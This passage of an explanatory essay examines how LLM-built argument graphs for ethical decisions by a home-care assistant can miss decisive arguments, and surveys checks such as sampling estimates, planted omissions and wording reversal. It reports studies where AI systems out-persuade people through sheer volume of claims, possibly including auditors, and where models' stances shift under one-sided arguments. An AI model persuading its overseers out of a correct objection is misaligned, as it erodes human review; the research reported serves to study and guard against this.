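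The chat is easier to use, but the model decides where the new argument goes. Suppose the doctor types that she told the patient to stop, and the model gives this a score of only 0.2. If the model correctly attaches it to "missed doses endanger him", the claim "tell her" ends at 0.48 and the assistant doesn't tell the daughter. If the model attaches it directly to "tell her" as another objection, that claim ends at 0.51 and the assistant tells the daughter. The doctor would have to look at the graph to notice the difference.

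She might have as many as 72 arguments to look at besides the claim, because the site allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, in two layers. Dejl and colleagues limit the depth to two layers to avoid overloading users, but they report no test of how well people can find mistakes in a graph of any size.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, argue for this kind of correction with the example of a physician who adds a missing contraindication, which may reverse a recommendation to prescribe a drug. They want each argument to link to the text it came from. This would help a reviewer catch unsupported claims but not missing arguments, which have no link to follow. They also list several open questions, including how easily people can find and correct mistakes, and whether doing so takes longer than working without the system.

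### Drawing arguments from documents

People whose documents supply the arguments may never see the case. ArgEval, the system in Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A model reads four clinical guidelines and builds a general argument graph for each of nine treatments. Each argument has a condition that determines which patients it applies to. For a new patient, a model extracts details such as age and tumour location from the case description, and the program removes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet. DF-QuAD then scores each treatment.

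The same approach could help the home-care assistant. A guideline on medicines might state that a missed dose is no cause for alarm if the prescriber has stopped the drug. The general graph would then contain the missing rebuttal before anyone knew about this patient, and the extraction step would have a specific fact to look for in his record. But a detail that matches no condition in the graph would not affect the verdict, however important it was, so the guidelines must already cover that kind of exception.

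An oncologist helped write an argument scheme for ArgEval, with critical questions about contraindications, evidence of benefit and better alternatives. The researchers compared versions of ArgEval with and without the scheme on 360 invented patients, whose correct treatments came from rules the oncologist had reviewed. The scheme improved the match with those treatments in six of eight comparisons, but in one of the other two it lowered the match from 84.9 to 70.1 percent.

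In ArgEval, having the model estimate a starting score for each treatment, instead of using 0.5, made the match worse in all eight comparisons. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high general score may still be wrong for a particular patient. The starting estimates in the debate study may have helped because they took the particular debate into account.

Because all patients share the general graphs, a correction for one patient also affects the others. The researchers tried this on a case where ArgEval had ranked high-dose radiotherapy and surgery too high. They raised the scores of the arguments against the radiotherapy, lowered the scores of those for it, and reworded the descriptions of two patient details so that the model would identify when surgery was unsuitable. The match across all the patients rose from 80.1 to 87.8 percent, slightly higher than the same model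 scored when asked directly.

The experiment shows how far a good correction can spread, but nobody added a missing argument. The graphs already contained the objections to both treatments, and the researchers made those objections affect the result. They also knew the right answers and chose a version of the system with room to improve. A mistaken correction would spread to later patients in the same way.

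### Do reviewers notice what is absent?

No one appears to have tested whether people notice a missing argument when a model gives reasons for an ethical decision. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In one experiment, physicians reviewed AI-written draft replies to patients and missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts that contained factual errors or harmful omissions (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as outright errors.

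It is somewhat surprising that omissions were not harder to spot than false statements, since a reader has to think of what is missing. The physicians who missed so many faulty drafts may have trusted them or read them quickly. If so, a warning that something could be missing might not help much unless they also had more time.

Models do detect added or altered content much more reliably than omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, one with a single known fault and one without it, and checked whether a judge model scored the faulty note lower. Eight versions of the judge did so in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the fault was added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 percent. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges useful for finding omissions in single notes.

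*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar failure with lists of acceptable answers. A model reviewer spotted items that didn't belong, but it proposed additions to complete lists about as often as it found real gaps in incomplete ones. More capable reviewers added items more readily but were no better at finding the missing ones. A doctor who asks a second model whether the assistant's graph lacks anything may therefore get plausible additions even when nothing is missing.

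The judges improved when Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts from the consultation and then check whether each was in the note. One version flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Another caught 24.6 percent, wrongly flagged 2.7 percent, and named the missing fact each time. Those detection rates are still low, but a person could use the same method. The assistant could show the doctor each recent entry in the medical record and ask whether the graph accounts for it, instead of asking her whether anything is missing. This approach helped the models, but it has not been tested with people.

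It would in any case work only for facts that someone has written down. The reviewers of clinical notes could compare them with a transcript, but no document lists everything that matters morally about telling a daughter her father's secret. The choice of reviewer may matter more than the method. The patient's doctor would probably notice the missing instruction at once, because she gave it, while a careful ethicist who had never met the patient might study the graph closely and still not think of it.

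### Who gets to contribute

People can also make the arguments one-sided. If the daughter edits the graph, she may add good reasons for telling her and leave the appeal to confidentiality with a low score. ArgLLM-App supports only one user at a time, so that user decides the final edits. Qnt-Arg gives each speaker an argument, but people who weren't in the discussion get one only if a speaker or the model raises their concerns.

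Sometimes the people affected can't take part. The assistant can't ask the daughter whether she would want to know that her father has stopped taking his drug, because asking would reveal that he has. Somebody else has to speak for her interests, such as a carer who knows the family or another patient's relative who has been in the same position.

A large public source doesn't remove the problem. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues acknowledge that the debates in EthiX may mainly reflect the concerns of parts of the Western world. Kialo users also vote on how much impact an argument has. Using these votes as base scores might disadvantage unusual points, just as the automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested favored common arguments. EthiX handles this fairly well. Deep in a debate, it included arguments with an impact score above zero, and could include those with a score of zero if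 the annotator judged them original.

### Reviewers who change their minds

A reviewer might also spot a problem and then let the model talk her out of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom discussed British policy questions with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Of the people who began by opposing the assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

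The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when they were given more false claims, since the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' typing speed and message length, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

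Hackenburg and colleagues say a misaligned system might influence the people who audit AI systems, among others. Their participants were members of the public talking to a system instructed to persuade them, whereas a doctor reviewing a graph knows the subject and sees arguments on both sides. But her position would be similar to theirs if she questioned the verdict in the chat and the model defended it at length. A graph of 72 arguments might have some of the same persuasive effect without any conversation.

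The AI's persuasive effect mostly wore off, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is reassuring about people's long-term opinions, but it doesn't help in a review, because the assistant acts on the verdict as soon as the doctor approves it. The result with the slower AI suggests showing the reviewer a few short arguments at a time and giving her as long as she wants with each. Nobody seems to have tried this on reviewers.

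### Asking people first

A designer can avoid some of this by collecting people's arguments before showing them the model's. The doctor would first write down what she thinks matters, using only her own knowledge of the patient. She could then use the model's list to find points she had overlooked, without it having influenced her first answer.

The experimental support comes from product ideas, where researchers can measure how much a set of ideas varies. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared many ways of generating product ideas and found that people working without AI produced the most diverse set. The second most diverse set came from having a person choose the problem and the AI then propose a solution. More variety doesn't make the ideas better, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with moral reasons. But the points that models tend to miss are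 the ones only one person makes, so it is a bad sign for a pipeline if seeing the model's answer makes people's contributions more alike.

A model can make people's ideas more alike by rewriting them, even when people write their ideas first. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses for car sensors and had most of them refine their ideas with a model before submitting them. The model rewrote some people's ideas, offered suggestions to others, and asked a third group questions. Questions led to a more varied set of ideas, while rewriting made the ideas more alike. However, expert raters judged the ideas substantially better when the model rewrote them. A second experiment with 640 people supported the findings.

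This is a reason to keep each person's original wording next to any polished version in an argument graph. It also counts against part of Qnt-Arg's design, since a model that writes every speaker's argument might remove what was unusual about it. A designer could test this by applying the same formula to some speakers' own sentences and comparing the verdicts.

The benefit of questions also fits the earlier proposal for inquiry dialogues between people and models. Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues argue in their position paper *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) that models should make people think instead of persuading them. They gave a model four roles: questioning the user's starting points, rebutting, offering alternatives and pointing out fallacies. When a user asked how to convince his parents to buy him a new phone, ordinary ChatGPT produced a strategy. With the roles, it produced a question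 about why he needed the phone. The paper includes sample conversations but no experiment with users.

A home-care assistant that worked this way would ask the patient why he had stopped taking the drug before making any argument for telling his daughter. He might answer that his doctor told him to stop, which is the argument that every other method might leave out. The assistant would still have to check with the doctor, because a patient who wants to keep a secret has a motive to say the doctor approved.

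## How can an argument set be tested before its verdict is used?

A home-care assistant can't question the patient and phone his doctor about every decision, so it needs a way to tell which verdicts to trust. Designers can choose from several checks, each suited to a different fault. Researchers have tried parts of these checks on models' answers to factual questions, on clinical notes and on formal graphs. No one appears to have tried them on arguments that a model wrote for an ethical decision.

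### Estimating what the model hasn't said yet

A designer can start by asking the model for its arguments many times, in a fresh conversation each time, and counting how often each argument appears. Ecologists count animals in much the same way. If many of the species in a survey turned up only once, there are probably others that nobody saw. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a formula for estimating the total, now called Chao1:

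$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}.$$

Here $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of distinct arguments that appeared, $f_1$ is the number that appeared exactly once, and $f_2$ is the number that appeared exactly twice. Suppose the model gives 12 distinct arguments about telling the daughter, four of them once and two of them twice. The estimate is 12 + 16/4 = 16, so the model could probably give about four more. Chao1 is a lower bound, so the true number may be higher.

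The *Good-Turing* estimate of coverage, $1 - f_1/n$, approximates the chance that the model's next argument is one it has already given, where $n$ counts every appearance of every argument. If the 12 arguments appeared 40 times in all, that chance is 0.9. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, divide the observed number by the coverage to estimate the total, which here would be about 13 instead of 16. They took ten answers per question from five small open models and found that a measure of variety based only on the observed answers was too low. Rare arguments are the ones a designer most needs to know about, but *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequency-based estimates also tend to undercount rare meanings when there are few samples.

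Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a refined Good-Turing method on a much larger scale. They asked nine models 1,000 times each to name a possible use for language models, and estimated that most had given only about 23 percent of their possible answers. To validate the method, they hid part of the models' output on another task, naming mathematical theorems, and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but they extrapolated to at most three times the observed data, while the 23 percent estimate extrapolates to 100 times the observed data. The percentage was also nearly the same for models whose estimated total number of answers differed several-fold, so it may partly be a product of the formula.

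The estimate also depends on which arguments the designer counts as the same. If two of the four arguments that appeared once are the same argument in different words, there are 11 distinct arguments, of which two appeared once and three appeared twice. Chao1 then gives 11 + 4/6, or about 11.7, so the estimated number of unseen arguments falls from four to less than one.

The formula estimates what the model could still generate when prompted this way, not what morality requires. If the assistant's prompt doesn't include the medical record, the model's output will never include the doctor's instruction, however often the designer asks, and neither will the estimate.

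### Planting an omission

The designer can test whether the model would miss such a point by writing cases in which the decisive consideration is known. One case might include several months of medical records, with the doctor's instruction in a single entry. The model writes its arguments as usual, and the designer checks whether the instruction is among them, whether it attacks "missed doses endanger him", and whether its score is high enough to change the verdict. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) describes a suitable measure of an argument's impact, which is the claim's final strength with the argument minus its strength without it. The instruction's impact on "tell her" is 0.235 − 0.55 = −0.315. A second version of the record, without the instruction, would show whether the model invents one.

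A few successes are weak evidence that a model rarely misses such points. A model that misses 14 percent of them would still succeed in 20 cases in a row about one time in 20. To be equally confident that the miss rate is below 5 percent, the designer would need 59 successes in a row.

Fox and colleagues tested models as judges by planting faults in clinical notes, and the same method should work for models that write arguments. But planted cases cover only the kinds of omission that somebody thought of, and whoever plants a point may make it too conspicuous. Adding irrelevant entries, like the distractions in MORPH-1K, would make the test more realistic.

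### Reversing the wording

After evaluating the claim "tell her", the designer can run the system again with the claim "keep the secret", so that the danger of missed doses becomes an attack and the request for confidentiality becomes a support. If the model writes the same arguments and gives them the same scores, DF-QuAD computes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 for the new claim. This and the 0.55 for "tell her" add up to 1, as the two strengths always do then if the claims' starting scores add up to 1. With such starting scores, a different total means that the claim's wording affected the arguments or their scores.

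Suppose on the second run the model gives the request 0.68 and the danger 0.65. "Keep the secret" then ends at 0.515, and both claims pass the threshold. The assistant would tell the daughter or stay silent depending on how the designer phrased the question.

Models do respond to wording of this kind. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) put 30 contentious historical, political and religious questions to five models. The open model gpt-oss-120b answered "no" to 30 percent of them, but disagreed on 63 percent when it had to answer "I agree" or "I disagree". *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked five models about all 107 issues on a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. It reworded the questions neutrally, but each model favoured the side the website lists as "pro" on 58 to 79 percent of the issues. This could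 be because the "pro" side is often the more popular one, or because the models tend to say yes.

Reversal can't reveal a slant that stays the same under both wordings. A model that always exaggerates the danger of missed doses would produce two strengths that add up to 1 and pass the test.

### How strong would a missing rebuttal have to be?

The designer can also calculate how strong a missing argument would have to be to change the verdict, which is where the earlier figure of about 0.14 comes from. With a support of $s = 0.7$ and an attack of $a = 0.6$, an unseen rebuttal of "missed doses endanger him" with strength $x$ would reduce the support to $s(1 - x)$. The claim starts at 0.5, so the verdict changes when the support falls below the attack:

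$$x > 1 - \frac{a}{s} = 1 - \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.14.$$

Even a weak rebuttal could exceed that threshold, so the verdict is fragile. The same calculation gives these thresholds for other missing arguments, before and after adding the doctor's instruction.

| Current verdict | Missing argument | Strength that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her (0.55) | Rebuttal of "missed doses endanger him" | 0.14 |
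| Tell her (0.55) | New objection to telling her | 0.25 |
| Keep quiet (0.235) | New reason for telling her | 0.57 |
| Keep quiet (0.235) | Rebuttal of the doctor's instruction | 0.84 |
| Keep quiet (0.235) | Rebuttal of the request for confidentiality | 0.88 |

The corrected verdict is much harder to overturn, and the decision to call an ambulance for the collapsed patient is harder still. If the only argument for calling is that he could die, with a score of 0.8, no rebuttal of that argument can bring the claim below 0.5, and a new objection would need a score above 0.8 to do so.

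For larger graphs, a program could search for these thresholds. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for small changes to arguments' starting scores that would produce a desired result. It often found such changes in small layered graphs, though it doesn't always succeed. The method changes the scores of existing arguments, but a designer could adapt it by attaching a blank rebuttal with a score of 0 to each argument. Under DF-QuAD, a blank rebuttal has no effect until the search raises its score.

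A verdict can have a low threshold even if no rebuttal strong enough to overturn it exists. Hard moral questions often have nearly balanced reasons, so this check will flag many correct verdicts. Combining it with the sampling estimate makes it more informative. If the model could probably give four more arguments, and most of those it has already given score well above 0.14, one of the four could easily change the verdict. The grounded semantics has no threshold to calculate, because a single unanswered attack on "tell her" is enough to defeat it.

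### Marking arguments as uncertain

Sometimes the designer can name a possible argument but doesn't know whether it is true. An *incomplete argumentation framework* divides both arguments and attacks into certain and uncertain ones. A *completion* is an ordinary framework that contains all the certain arguments and any selection of the uncertain ones. Between the arguments present, it includes every certain attack and any selection of the uncertain ones. An argument is *necessarily* accepted if the semantics accepts it in every completion, and *possibly* accepted if it does so in at least one.

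In the value-based version of the patient's case, safety ranks above confidentiality, so "tell her" defeats "keep quiet". Suppose the designer adds two uncertain arguments. "His doctor told him to stop" attacks "tell her", and "the doctor meant a different drug" and the first argument attack each other. The grounded semantics gives these results:

| Uncertain arguments present | Verdict |
|---|---|
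| Neither | Tell her |
| Only "the doctor meant a different drug" | Tell her |
| Only "his doctor told him to stop" | Keep quiet |
| Both | None |

"Tell her" is therefore possibly but not necessarily accepted, and the assistant shouldn't act on it yet.

The table also shows why it helps to ask first whether the doctor told him to stop. If the doctor never did, the verdict is "tell her" in both remaining completions, and nobody needs to find out which drug she meant. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* calls an argument *stable* when its status is the same in every completion, and *relevance* is the problem of finding which uncertainties to investigate to reach stability. An intake system for reports of online trade fraud, which hundreds of people have used daily since 2019, applies a related method to stop asking questions once the answers can't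 change the outcome. In *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues extend the analysis of stability and relevance to arguments built from premises and rules, with the Netherlands Police's criminal investigations in mind.

The same framework can represent uncertainty about how values rank. Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues point out in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* that if one value ranks at least as high as another, but nobody knows whether it ranks strictly higher, the attack from the argument based on the other value becomes uncertain. For example, if safety might only tie with confidentiality, "keep quiet" might succeed in attacking "tell her", and then neither is accepted.

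The number of completions doubles with each uncertain argument, so 20 uncertain arguments produce more than a million. For the grounded semantics, checking an ordinary framework takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the graph. Checking possible acceptance is NP-complete and checking necessary acceptance is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every graph. In practice, these checks often take little time. Baumeister and colleagues tested necessary acceptance on 4,200 incomplete frameworks adapted from a solver competition. Their program took about ten seconds on average and exceeded its 15-minute limit on 19 frameworks, compared with 329 for a program that went through the completions one by one. Either program could easily handle an ArgLLM graph with seven nodes.

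The more serious limitation is that the framework covers only arguments that someone has thought to name. Adding an unnamed "possible objection" to every argument wouldn't help, because some completion would then defeat almost any verdict. The sampling check can supply better candidates, such as arguments the model gave only once.

### Can another model raise the alarm?

If a designer shows the finished argument set to a second model and asks whether the verdict is safe, the arguments can sway that model's answer.

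Cisneros-Velarde also gave the five models between three and seven simple arguments for one answer to each question, after checking by hand that none contained false information. When the arguments appeared as a block of text, the share of "yes" answers rose from 10 to 43 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 13 to 60 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Across all the models and formats, agreement with the arguments mostly rose and never fell. Arguments taken from other questions had less effect, which suggests that the models were responding to the content and not just agreeing. Most answers still didn't switch to the side the arguments supported. The study left out strongly moral topics because factual arguments are hard to find for some of them, and supporting arguments of any kind are hard to find for others.

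Triedman and Shmatikov's experiments used arguments written by people, including sets that favoured one side three to one and sets that were entirely one-sided. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always supported removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97 percent of the time after reading only arguments against. Some stances didn't change, and a few shifted slightly away from the side the arguments favoured.

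Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83 percent of the time when the prompt contained no arguments. When the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones, its refusals on such topics disappeared. A model used to raise an alarm about an argument set may therefore judge a case it would otherwise have declined, because it has read the arguments it is meant to check.

Changing one's mind after reading good arguments is reasonable, but the same experiments suggest that the second model would be better used to find missing arguments. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When a single argument in favour was added, it opposed the law only 6.7 percent of the time. The second model could therefore list its own considerations before it sees the assistant's, and a program could flag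 any point that appears only on the second model's list. A person would still have to check each flagged point.

If a second model checked an argument set and flagged no omission, that would be only weak evidence that the set is complete. Suppose one in ten argument sets lacks a decisive point, and the second model detects omissions as well as Fox and colleagues' better judge did, flagging about 37 percent of incomplete sets and 6 percent of complete ones. If it raises no flag, the chance that the set is incomplete falls only from 10 to 7 percent. A flag raises it to about 40 percent, which is enough to justify looking in the record.

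### When a check fails

If the verdict depends on a fact that somebody knows, the assistant should ask that person. The designer can rank the questions by whether their answers could change the verdict, and the assistant can stop asking when no remaining answer could change it. In the patient's case, the assistant would look for an instruction from the doctor before asking how upset the daughter would be.

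If the model misses planted points, or many of its sampled arguments appeared only once, the designer should widen the search. Sampling the same model again may find the remaining arguments it can produce, but if it missed a planted point in every sample, the designer needs a different prompt, another source of arguments or access to more records. If reversing the wording changes the verdict, more arguments may not help. Someone other than the model should then score the arguments, and the assistant should withhold its verdict until they have.

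Withholding a fragile verdict is also right when nobody can settle the open question in time. McCabe and colleagues note that abstaining may be prudent when a system's uncertainty is high and the stakes are serious. The designer should write down the conditions for abstaining before seeing any verdicts, because it would otherwise be easy to withhold only the unwelcome ones.

While the assistant waits, saying nothing to the daughter has the same immediate effect as deciding to keep the secret. The designer therefore needs to choose what the assistant does by default for each kind of decision, based on which mistake would be easier to undo. If a day without the drug is safe, the assistant should contact the doctor and say nothing to the daughter yet, because it can still tell her tomorrow but can't undo a disclosure. If the patient has collapsed, it should call an ambulance before running any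 checks.
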